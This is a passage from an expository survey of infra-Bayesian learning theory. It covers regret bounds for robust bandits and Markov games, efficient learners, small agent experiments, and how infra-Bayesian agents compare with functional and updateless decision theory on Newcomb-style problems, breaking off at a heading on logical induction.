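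The upper bound covers only hypotheses that restrict the mean outcome by linear equations. Inequalities such as "B pays at least 0.7" don't prevent learning with two slot machines, but they can when there are infinitely many. In Kosoy's counterexample, whose hypotheses approach inequalities in $D$ dimensions, regret grows at least as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. The exponent is 0.5 for five dimensions and 0.9 for twenty-one, so no single rate better than linear growth works for every dimension.

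Stochastic linear bandits, in which the expected reward is a linear function of the arm's features, are a special case where the outcome is the reward alone and the equations fix its mean. For $D$ features, the thesis's bound scales as $D^2\sqrt N$. This matches the $\sqrt N$ growth of the best ordinary bound, but is larger by a factor of $D$ than the $D\sqrt N$ that Varsha Dani and colleagues had already proved.

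Repeated zero-sum games with an unknown payoff matrix are another special case, for which Kosoy obtains a regret bound that grows only with the logarithm of $N$ if the possible matrices are sufficiently distinct. But the bound also contains the product of the two players' numbers of strategies, raised to the power 17/3. With ten strategies each, that factor is about 200 billion, so the bound is of little use for games of ordinary length.

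### The decision-estimation coefficient

Dylan Foster and colleagues had developed a general measure of difficulty for ordinary interactive learning, the decision-estimation coefficient. It measures the conflict between earning reward and gathering evidence. Suppose an agent estimates that arms A and B both pay 0.5, while some hypothesis agrees about A but puts B at 0.9. An agent that only plays A will never find evidence against that hypothesis, and loses 0.4 per round if it is true. Playing B some of the time would settle the matter. The coefficient is the worst remaining regret under the best mixture of actions:

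$$\min_{p}\max_{M}\Bigl\{\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[f^M(a)]\;\Big|\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\bigl[D_H^2(\bar M(a),M(a))\bigr]\le\varepsilon^2\Bigr\}$$

Here $\bar M$ is the current estimate, $p$ is the mixture of actions, and $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. The condition selects the hypotheses that can barely be distinguished from the estimate using the chosen actions.

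Appel and Kosoy adapt this to credal sets. They use a one-way distance from the estimate to the hypothesis, which is zero whenever the hypothesis allows everything in the estimate. If the estimate is that a coin is fair, the hypothesis that its chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is at distance zero, because flips of a fair coin could never refute it. They also measure regret against the reward expected under the estimate, because the environment may not be the worst case the hypothesis allows. Finally, they soften the cutoff, so that a hypothesis at squared distance $2\varepsilon^2$, which the ordinary definition would exclude, can count with half weight. They call the result the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, and $\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon$ below denotes its value for the worst possible estimate.

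Their main theorem bounds the regret of an algorithm that repeatedly estimates the environment and then plays the mixture of actions that minimizes the coefficient:

$$\mathrm{REG}\le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$$

The term $\beta$ limits the estimator's total inaccuracy, $\alpha$ limits how much it overestimates the reward in total, and $\delta$ is the probability that either limit fails. $\alpha$ needs separate treatment with credal sets, but not in ordinary learning, where an accurate estimate can't be very optimistic. For example, suppose an arm's reward is 0.8, so the hypothesis that it is at least 0.7 is true. If the estimator keeps predicting 0.9, its prediction never conflicts with the hypothesis but is 0.1 too high in every round.

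Appel and Kosoy deal with this by building the estimator as an imaginary prediction market, an idea partly taken from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds conflict with it. An additional, pessimistic bettor profits if the odds overestimate the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor can win more than that total, which limits both kinds of error. For a finite set of hypotheses, the limit on inaccuracy is close to that of ordinary Bayesian updating.

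The lower bounds are weaker than in the ordinary theory, where upper and lower bounds nearly meet. Leaving aside the cost of estimation, they compare as follows:

| Coefficient shrinks as | Regret is at most about | Regret is at least about |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | no bound from this theorem |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

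Despite the gap, the coefficient still gives a usable test of what an agent can learn. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can keep regret below a fixed power of $T$ smaller than 1. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and a good enough estimator exists, the paper's algorithm can keep regret below such a power of $T$.

For robust linear bandits, the theorem reduces the regret bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$. This matches how regret scales with dimension in ordinary linear bandits, a result the thesis had left as an open problem.

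### Unknown Markov games

A Markov game is a game with states, in which the players' moves determine the probabilities of the next state. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, by Tian and colleagues, studies an agent that must learn such a game while playing it. In 2023, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesian theory should subsume their result. Her thesis could not do this because its setting has no states.

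Appel and Kosoy treat a whole episode as one round. The action is the policy for that episode, and the observation is everything that happens in it. The hypotheses are robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action allow a set of distributions over the next state and reward. Such a process is equivalent to a zero-sum Markov game in which the second player chooses the distribution, so the setting of Tian and colleagues is a special case. An ordinary episodic Markov decision process is a narrower case, in which every set has one member.

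Whether the new theorem also supersedes the old one depends on the number of episodes. For $T$ episodes of length $H$, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, Tian and colleagues proved a regret bound of about $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$. Appel and Kosoy prove a bound of about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, under a condition that roughly limits the total reward of an episode to 1. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, rescaling the rewards to meet this condition adds another factor of $H$. The new bound is then lower only when $T$ exceeds about $S^7A$, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions.

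The new algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any efficient algorithm can achieve $\sqrt T$ growth in this setting. Qiaomin Xie and colleagues have an efficient algorithm that achieves it when the agent can see the opponent's moves. That assumption suits a real opponent better than it suits Murphy, who only represents what the agent does not know. Both papers assume that each episode starts afresh, so neither bound covers an agent that can make a permanent mistake.

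### Agnostic learning as a worst case

Kosoy and Pathak present robust bandits as an alternative to agnostic learning. One form of agnostic learning, in which the agent competes with the hypothesis closest to the truth, can also be recast in infra-Bayesian terms. Let $h_\pi$ be the distribution over histories that hypothesis $h$ gives under policy $\pi$, and $e_\pi$ the distribution in environment $e$. The total variation distance $d(e_\pi,h_\pi)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same event. For a utility $U$ between 0 and 1, score the policy by

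$$V(\pi)=\min_e\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{e_\pi}[U]+d(e_\pi,h_\pi)\bigr)$$

Murphy may now choose any environment at all, but has to pay the agent for departing from the hypothesis. The expectations of a function between 0 and 1 under two distributions never differ by more than their total variation distance. So for every $e$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{e_\pi}[U]+d(e_\pi,h_\pi)\ge\mathbb{E}_{h_\pi}[U]$$

with equality when $e$ is $h$ itself. The score is therefore exactly the expected utility under the hypothesis.

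For example, suppose a policy succeeds with probability 0.8 under the hypothesis, and success is worth 1. If Murphy lowers the probability to 0.5, the distance is at least 0.3, so the score cannot fall below 0.8. This bound depends on the range of the utility. If success were worth 2, Murphy could lower the expected utility from 1.6 to 1 while the distance added as little as 0.3 to the score.

The recasting preserves every choice, and for a single hypothesis it changes nothing about how the agent plans. It is useful because it makes the hypothesis apply in every environment. If a learning agent's score is within $\rho$ of the best score, then in an environment at distance $d$ from the hypothesis, its expected utility is at least the hypothesis's optimal value minus $d + \rho$. When the agent has such a guarantee for every hypothesis in a class, the hypotheses closest to the environment give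 the most useful bounds.

The 2024 to 2026 theorems do not supply that guarantee directly. It relies on adding a constant to expected utility, which infradistributions allow but the credal sets in those theorems do not. The distance between distributions over whole histories can also become large over long periods, even when a hypothesis is only slightly wrong. If a coin has a 0.51 chance of heads and the hypothesis is 0.5, the distance is about 0.68 after 10,000 flips and above 0.99 after 100,000, which leaves the guarantee nearly empty.

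A milder version uses credal sets, replacing the hypothesis's distribution for each action with a ball of total variation radius 0.01 around it. The ball contains the true coin's distribution in every round, and using it lowers the guaranteed value by at most 0.01 per round. The theorems then apply if the class of enlarged hypotheses is still learnable.

### What a computer can learn efficiently

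The thesis and the 2025 paper address how much experience an agent needs, but not how much computing time. Kosoy and Pathak give the first efficient learner for a family of robust bandits with infinitely many arms. In this family, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear in both, and linear equations restrict the mean outcome. The learner's running time is polynomial in the problem size and the number of rounds $T$, and its regret grows as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Stochastic linear bandits on a ball are a special case, so a known lower bound for them shows that no learner can improve on $\sqrt T$ by more than logarithmic factors.

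The learner maintains an ellipsoid containing the combinations of arm and mean outcome for which it has evidence. It chooses an arm optimistically, plays it, and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome falls well outside it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only about $\log T$ of them can occur. The learner may never discover every outcome the true hypothesis allows, but outcomes that never occur can't reduce its reward.

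A simpler version plays each arm for a fixed block of about $T^{2/3}$ rounds, and its regret also grows as $T^{2/3}$. The better version ends a block as soon as the outcomes are surprising enough. Over a million rounds, regret is about 10,000 for the simpler version and 1,000 for the better one, ignoring constant factors. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that worked from their notes.

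Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance unless P equals NP. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list. This is a natural case because the thesis represents any finite set of outcomes this way. Another is to let the arms form a general polytope. In both cases, even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis cannot efficiently find the best arm in every instance. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. These results concern the hardest instances and do not rule out good approximations in practice.

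### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). The agent stores an infradistribution as a finite list of its corner points and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. As a check, they gave it a single corner point containing the same prior as a Bayesian agent. In four two-armed bandit problems with matched random seeds, the two agents' choices and regret were identical, as they should be if Bayesian learning is a special case of infra-Bayesian learning.

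In another experiment, the chance of reward lay between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2, and could change in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per round than it would have with arm 1, when the chance of reward is 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. An agent that always plays arm 1 can fall short by 0.5. The Bayesian agents had priors that placed all their weight on one corner of the allowed range, and some of them therefore chose arm 1. The experiment shows how much a Bayesian agent depends on its prior, but Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

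Another experiment tested learning with a bandit that may contain a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but assumes that Murphy chooses whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky. The greedy agent plays the arm with the highest expected reward, while the Thompson agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and plays the best arm under that hypothesis.

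| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson, prior 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson, prior 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
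| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson, prior 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong, but no better than a greedy Bayesian whose prior is right. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is 39.6, which is 99 times that of the greedy Bayesian. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which the trap has a 1 per cent chance of going off. Each pull of the trapped arm adds an average of 9.6 to regret, and each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4. The agent's median regret therefore means it played the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds.

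With the same figures, a greedy Bayesian chooses the better-paying arm only if its prior is badly wrong. Once it knows which arm pays more, it expects that arm to earn 0.7 minus ten times the probability that the world is risky. It avoids the arm if this is below 0.3, which means any probability above 4 per cent. A prior of 10 per cent, far below the true figure of 99 per cent, would therefore have made it as cautious as the infra-Bayesian rule.

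These experiments measure regret against the best policy for the true world, which is a stricter standard than the one in the theorems. Aryal and colleagues report that, by this measure, their agent's regret bounds still grow linearly with time. In the experiment with changing rewards, an agent that always plays arm 2 has no regret under the infra-Bayesian definition, even when arm 1 gives a higher reward in every round. The researchers' implementation handles only stateless problems with small sets of hypotheses, so it does not yet test the theory on tasks that take several steps.

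## Infra-Bayesianism and rival decision theories

In a large class of decision problems where a predictor responds to what the agent is going to do, infra-Bayesian agents can obtain the payoff that functional decision theory recommends. They do this by planning for the worst case, without reasoning about how the predictor's calculation depends on their own. The main exceptions are problems in which a wrong prediction can keep the agent out of the situation that would show the prediction was wrong.

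### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only the first of two boxes (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The second box contains $1,000. Omega, a reliable predictor, has already put $1,000,000 in the first box if it predicted one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise.

Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. The first box is already full or empty, so taking the second box as well always adds $1,000, and the theory recommends two-boxing. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by the outcomes an agent should expect after learning that it has taken them. One-boxing is strong evidence that the first box is full, so the theory recommends one-boxing.

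Functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which Omega may also have computed to make its prediction. If the output is "one box", Omega's calculation gives the same answer and the box is full, so this theory also recommends one-boxing. Updateless decision theory reaches the same conclusion by choosing, before any observations come in, the complete policy with the highest expected utility. The two theories agree on all the problems below, and Kosoy treats them as nearly the same.

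Counterfactual mugging is one of two other problems that show why evidential decision theory is not enough. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns $499,950 on average, and a policy of refusing earns nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100, so an agent following either causal or evidential decision theory refuses.

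In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000 if either the house has termites or the owner will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. For an owner who has the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, which is correct because a policy of paying does not affect whether the house has termites and costs an extra $990 on average.

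Kosoy said on AXRP that updateless decision theory was supposed to succeed in all these problems, but that nobody had fully defined it mathematically before infra-Bayesianism.

### Learning to face a predictor

Kosoy objects to the way decision theorists usually pose such problems. They give the agent a finished model and ask what it should do, but each theory needs a different kind of model. Evidential decision theory needs a probability distribution, causal decision theory needs a network of physical causes, and functional decision theory needs a network that also includes logical dependence. She argues that decision theorists should first ask whether an agent could learn such a model. The simplest way to give the agent a chance to learn one is to repeat the problem.

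In repeated Newcomb's problem, almost any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm learns to one-box, because it earns $1,000,000 in the rounds when it takes one box and $1,000 in the rounds when it takes two. One-boxing is therefore weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism in particular. Repeated counterfactual mugging is a better test. After heads, an ordinary learner loses $100 by paying and nothing by refusing. The million dollars comes in other rounds and depends on what the learner would have done on heads, so the learner does not connect it with paying. Kosoy says that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in this problem and in repeated XOR blackmail.

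Kosoy claims that infra-Bayesian agents solve the repeated problems as a side effect of handling nonrealizability. Omega can simulate the agent, so the agent cannot simulate Omega, and none of its hypotheses can describe Omega completely. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave Omega's predictions open. If the prior includes the right hypothesis of this kind, and the problem satisfies a condition called pseudocausality, she says the agent converges to the payoff of the best policy chosen in advance, assuming Omega predicts correctly.

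### The Nirvana trick

The hypothesis has to leave the prediction open and also specify that Omega is reliable. If Murphy could choose any prediction, a one-boxer might find the box empty and get nothing, while a two-boxer would get at least $1,000, so a maximin agent would two-box.

Kosoy and Appel do this by adding an imaginary outcome called Nirvana, which has the highest possible utility and occurs whenever the agent's action contradicts Omega's prediction:

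| Agent's choice | Murphy predicts one-boxing | Murphy predicts two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so Murphy always predicts correctly. The agent then compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. If Omega is reliable, Nirvana never happens, so the agent never sees evidence against the hypothesis.

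The method also works for counterfactual mugging. Suppose the agent would pay, but Murphy predicts that it would refuse. The coin lands heads half the time, and the agent then pays, contradicting the prediction and leading to Nirvana. If Nirvana is valuable enough, Murphy does better by predicting payment. In XOR blackmail, if Murphy wrongly predicts that the owner would pay, the owner receives the letter whenever there are no termites and contradicts the prediction by refusing.

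*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a post in the infra-Bayesianism sequence, gives a general method that constructs one environment for each policy Omega might predict. In each environment, the prediction is fixed, and the agent goes to Nirvana if it ever departs from the predicted policy. Murphy then chooses among these environments. The method uses only the description of the problem and does not require knowing the best policy beforehand.

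### Deriving Nirvana from updating

Kosoy said on AXRP that she first introduced the trick ad hoc. She and Appel later found that it follows from a natural way of updating on one's own actions.

The derivation starts with a hypothesis about complete histories, which include the agent's action. For Newcomb's problem, the hypothesis allows two histories but does not specify which will occur: Omega predicts one-boxing and the agent one-boxes, or Omega predicts two-boxing and the agent two-boxes. To evaluate one-boxing, the agent updates on the fact that it one-boxes. An infra-Bayesian update also requires a value for the histories that this fact rules out.

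When an agent updates on an ordinary observation, it uses the utility it would have obtained in the other branches, which keeps it consistent with its original plan. But when an agent evaluates an action, it has no reason to care what would have happened if it had chosen another. It could give the histories excluded by that action the lowest utility, 0, or the highest, 1.

Suppose two distributions in the set give the action probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the action leads to a utility of 0.5 under both. If excluded histories count as 0, the scores are 0.1 and 0.4, so the worst case comes from the distribution that gives the action the lower probability. If they count as 1, the scores are 0.9 and 0.6, so the worst case comes from the other distribution. Appel prefers the second result because an agent should not base its forecast of an action on the distributions that gave it the least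 probability.

The Nirvana trick gives excluded histories the highest utility. In Newcomb's problem, updating on one-boxing leaves the first history worth $1,000,000 and turns the second into Nirvana. Kosoy also describes a contradiction as an empty set of probability distributions. Murphy has nothing to choose from in an empty set, and the minimum over it is infinity by convention.

The derivation still leaves someone to choose the hypothesis, and a poor choice can produce strange behaviour. The cosmic ray problem, a standard objection to evidential decision theory, illustrates this. An agent gets 0.4 for going left and 0.5 for going right. Very rarely, cosmic rays reverse its decision and damage it, leaving it with 0. If the agent is almost certain that it will go left, it may treat going right as evidence of damage. It then goes left, which confirms its belief. The infra-Bayesian agent's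 choice depends on how the problem is written down:

| Hypothesis | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution: 99.9% left and undamaged, 0.1% right and damaged | 0.4006 | 0.999 |
| Two distributions: certainly left and undamaged, or certainly right and damaged | 0.4 | 0 |
| Two distributions: the agent intends left or intends right, and rays reverse either decision 0.1% of the time | 0.4006 | 0.5005 |

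Under the first hypothesis, the agent goes right only because the hypothesis gives that action almost no probability. The whole 0.999 is the imaginary value of contradicting the hypothesis, because going right under it always comes with damage and is worth 0. Under the second hypothesis, going right causes the rays, so going left is sensible. Under the third, the rays are rare accidents, so the agent is correct to go right. Appel concludes that a hypothesis should leave the agent's choice open, with a separate distribution for each action.

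Appel also calls modal decision theory a special case of infra-Bayesianism. A modal agent searches for proofs about its own actions and takes any action it proves it will not take. Like infra-Bayesianism, modal decision theory therefore gives the highest value to contradicting a belief about oneself. This similarity does not by itself show that every modal agent has an infra-Bayesian counterpart that makes the same choices.

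### The theorems about updateless behaviour

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves a direct connection with updateless decision theory. Let $S$ be a set of environments whose behaviour may depend on the agent's whole policy, as Omega's does. Write $\pi\cdot e$ for the distribution over histories when policy $\pi$ meets environment $e$. The theorem translates $S$ into an infra-Bayesian hypothesis $\Theta$, which assigns each policy a set of possible outcomes, such that for every utility function $U$

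$$\arg\max_\pi \inf_{e\in S}\mathbb{E}_{\pi\cdot e}[U]=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}[U]$$

The left side is the set of policies with the best worst case over $S$, and the right side is the set that the infra-Bayesian agent ranks highest. If $S$ contains only one environment, the left side is the set of policies that do best in it, which are the ones updateless decision theory recommends. Updateless choice in a known environment is therefore a special case of infra-Bayesian choice, even when several policies tie for best.

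The theorem requires that policy changes in the very distant future have little effect on the present. For example, it covers an Omega that fills the box if it predicts one-boxing for the next 100 rounds, but not an Omega that fills the box only if it predicts one-boxing in every round forever. Without such a condition, there might be no best policy.

A second theorem shows that, after any history, the agent ranks the ways of continuing exactly as it would have at the start, provided it remembers its policy for the branches that did not occur. An agent that planned to pay in counterfactual mugging therefore still wants to pay after seeing heads.

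These results do not explain how the agent learns its situation. The environments in $S$ already specify what would happen under every policy, including how Omega would respond. Functional decision theorists consider specifying this the hard part, because it requires an account of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls its treatment of the standard problems "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the correct hypothesis. Kosoy's claim about repeated problems is more ambitious, since the agent has to find that hypothesis among others.

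### Pseudocausality

The Nirvana trick works only if a wrong prediction has some chance of being exposed. In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. Omega fills the first box if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full.

The best policy is to one-box on seeing a full box, which earns $1,000,000 if Omega is perfect. But suppose Murphy predicts that the agent would take both. The agent then sees an empty first box, takes both and gets $1,000. The prediction was about what the agent would do with a full box, which it never sees, so it cannot prove the prediction wrong and never reaches Nirvana. The best policy and always two-boxing therefore have the same worst case of $1,000, and the agent has no reason to prefer the best one.

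Pseudocausality excludes problems like this. It requires that what happens to the agent not depend on what it would do in situations that have no chance of arising. More precisely, suppose a distribution over histories is possible when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and another policy $\pi'$ acts the same way in every situation to which the distribution gives positive probability. Then the distribution must also be possible under $\pi'$.

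Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor violates this condition. An agent that always two-boxes can find the box empty and take both boxes. An agent that one-boxes only when it sees a full box would also take both if the box were empty, but a perfect Omega would never show it an empty box.

The condition allows some transparent-box problems. Suppose instead that Omega fills the box if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it *empty*. If Murphy wrongly predicts two-boxing, the agent sees an empty box, takes only that box and exposes the error. According to *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, perfect predictors cause trouble when the agent accepts a loss in a good situation to make that situation possible, but not when it accepts a loss in a bad situation to stop that situation from arising. By this test, Parfit's hitchhiker also fails the condition if the driver predicts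 perfectly. In that problem, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only after predicting that the traveller will pay once safely in town.

Kosoy compares pseudocausality to the conditions philosophers have proposed for a fair decision problem. Some defenders of causal decision theory say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because Omega rewards a particular kind of agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed a predecessor of functional decision theory, replied that a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's actions, not on the algorithm that produced them. Pseudocausality admits more problems than the causal theorists' condition but slightly fewer than Yudkowsky's. Kosoy told AXRP that pseudocausality may be a good enough standard, but she was not sure.

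### Attempts to relax the condition

The easiest remedy is to add a little noise, for example by making the box in transparent Newcomb full 1 per cent of the time whatever Omega predicts. If Murphy wrongly predicts two-boxing, the agent then has a 1 per cent chance of seeing a full box and proving Murphy wrong. If Nirvana has infinite utility, even this small chance forces Murphy to predict correctly.

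With a finite Nirvana, the number of rounds matters. If Nirvana is worth $1,001,000, the most the boxes can hold, then in a single round the mispredicted agent expects $11,000. A correctly predicted two-boxer expects the same, so the agent still has no reason to prefer the good policy. Now suppose the problem repeats, and the agent receives $1,001,000 in every round after it exposes a wrong prediction. Murphy can keep the box empty for only 99 rounds on average before the agent exposes one. The agent loses $999,000 in each of those rounds, or about $99 million in total, which is less than $100 per round over a million rounds. A learning agent can therefore approach the right payoff without an infinite reward if the problem repeats enough times.

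If Omega makes no mistakes, the agent can supply the noise itself. It imagines that a biased coin occasionally reverses its intended action. Omega must predict the intention before the coin lands, but fills the box according to the resulting action. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent intends to two-box, a reversal leads Omega to fill the box, and the agent reaches a situation where its real intention contradicts the prediction. The agent loses a little by sometimes acting against its intention. Kosoy calls this "a little hacky", though she notes that learning algorithms often need random exploration anyway.

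Another variant allows infinitesimal probabilities. It records which events of probability zero are still possible, so Murphy cannot ignore Nirvana even if the chance of reaching it is smaller than any positive real number. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* shows that this covers problems that violate pseudocausality, including perfect transparent Newcomb. But the mathematics is much more complicated, and the argument about repeated rounds no longer helps, because an agent with an infinitesimal chance of exposing Murphy can wait forever without doing so.

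Infra-Bayesian physicalism also has a weaker fairness condition, although Kosoy and Appel developed the theory for a different purpose. In an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that the usual theories describe the world from the agent's point of view, as a stream of actions and observations, which can make absurd hypotheses look simple. If someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, the AI may seriously consider that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. That event is simple to describe in terms of the AI's observations, but would be very complicated to write into the laws of physics.

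A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from the outside. The agent knows its own source code, looks for places in the universe where that code is running, and expects to see whatever inputs the code receives there. The hypothesis can therefore account for the agent's program running outside the agent's own body, such as inside a predictor. But Kosoy told Filan that ordinary infra-Bayesianism already handles predictors, and that the main benefit of physicalism resembles having a better prior.

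The noisy version can use the ordinary learning theory because adding noise makes the problem pseudocausal. Kosoy wrote in her later discussion of repeated games that she and Appel had not yet described a learning theory for physicalism. Physicalism might recommend the right choice in more problems, but there was not yet a guarantee that an agent could learn to make that choice.

### Games between learning agents

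Agents that try to predict each other face a similar difficulty. Bayesian learning works well in a game if each player's prior includes the other player's actual strategy, a condition known as a grain of truth. But an agent has to be more complex than its hypotheses, so one agent may be able to include the other among its hypotheses, but two agents usually cannot both do so. The grain-of-truth problem is therefore a case of nonrealizability. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed reflective oracles as a way around it, but Kosoy objects that the agents would have to agree in advance on which oracle to use.

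An infra-Bayesian agent can play a game without modelling its opponent, using only a hypothesis that specifies the rules and allows the opponent to do anything. If the agent can learn the rules, its average payoff eventually reaches at least the maximin value, the most it can guarantee against any opponent. In a zero-sum game, this is the best it can expect against a competent opponent. In other games, the maximin value may be much less than the agent could get if the players cooperated.

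In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. The maximin value is 1, so two agents who defect for ever still satisfy the infra-Bayesian guarantee. According to the folk theorem, when patient players repeat a game, almost any achievable payoffs above the maximin values can occur in a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Kosoy considers the guarantee disappointing because it secures a payoff compatible with equilibrium but does not require the agent to learn anything about the other player's reasoning.

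She also rejects the common view that tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, has already solved the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium if the players are patient enough, but so is permanent defection. If the game has a fixed, known length, permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which expands a draft by Kosoy, proposes a learning algorithm that might do better. In a two-player game, the agents typically reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, where no other outcome would help one without hurting the other. Mutual defection is not efficient, because both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Kosoy describes the process as trial and error that continues until an outcome lasts. For example, an agent might first pursue the payoff of 3, find that its partner will not keep cooperating, and settle for 2.

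The argument has important gaps. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* calls itself an informal sketch and says that even two-player games do not always end efficiently. Kosoy claimed convergence only in a limit, under assumptions about the learning algorithm that she did not yet fully understand. She said she had not written out the full proof, which she expected to be fairly straightforward for deterministic hypotheses and possibly "quite hairy" for random ones. The regret bounds that Appel and Kosoy published in 2025 compare an agent with the payoff it can guarantee against an arbitrary opponent, which is only 1 in the prisoner's dilemma above, so they do not fill the gap.

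### One-shot problems

Repeated problems may be the wrong test of functional decision theory. Much of its appeal is that it recommends one-boxing in a Newcomb's problem that will never recur, and cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma against an agent that reasons the same way. An agent that one-boxes because one-boxing has always worked need not have a view about the single case.

Kosoy replies that an agent must get its model from somewhere, and that she expects even deductive reasoning to be the product of a learning algorithm. She builds on Abram Demski's idea that every game is a repeated game in "logical time". An agent facing a problem once can still run many thought experiments about it beforehand, and learn from them as it would from real rounds. The amount of computation available for these experiments takes the place of the number of rounds. Her framework for "metacognitive"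 agents separates this internal learning from learning in the physical world, where a mistake may be irreversible. She thinks the framework will extend the haggling results to one-shot games.

This answers the objection only in part. Repeated thought experiments can teach an agent about a predictor only if they represent the predictor accurately enough, and the agent may have no earlier experience of it. Kosoy acknowledges a related unsolved problem, in which two agents meet once and can read each other's source code but still have to learn what source code means from encounters with many other agents. She has only vague ideas about how to treat this case.

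### Payoffs and reasoning

Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesian agents show "behavior that's more or less equivalent" to that of functional decision theory. That is a fair description for pseudocausal problems if the agent has or can learn the right hypothesis. The translation is explicit and preserves the recommended choices. In other problems, such as transparent Newcomb, the basic theory can lose the payoff entirely, and the variants that recover it require noise or further mathematics.

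The reasoning differs even where the choices agree. A functional decision theorist one-boxes because Omega's prediction depends on the same function as the choice. An infra-Bayesian agent one-boxes because a wrong prediction would lead to Nirvana and so can't be the worst case. It doesn't need to know that Omega runs a copy of its decision procedure, or to say what would be true if that procedure had a different output.

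One critic took the failure in transparent Newcomb as a sign that infra-Bayesianism selects actions by how good they look across a set of possibilities, when it should select them by what logically causes the agent to succeed. Infra-Bayesianism has no general account of logical causation. But functional decision theory assumes the agent already knows which facts depend on its decision, while an infra-Bayesian agent can in some cases learn to act well without that knowledge.

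## Infra-Bayesianism and logical induction

Infra-Bayesianism and logical induction loosen different requirements of ordinary Bayesian theory. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave part of the world undescribed, while a logical inductor can change its beliefs by thinking, without observing anything new. Abram Demski, who has worked on decision theory for logical inductors, suspects that a broader theory contains both. Kosoy thinks infra-Bayesian agents can get most of what is valuable in logical induction by running programs and learning from the results. Neither view rests on a theorem showing that one theory is a special case of the other.

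### A market in mathematical statements

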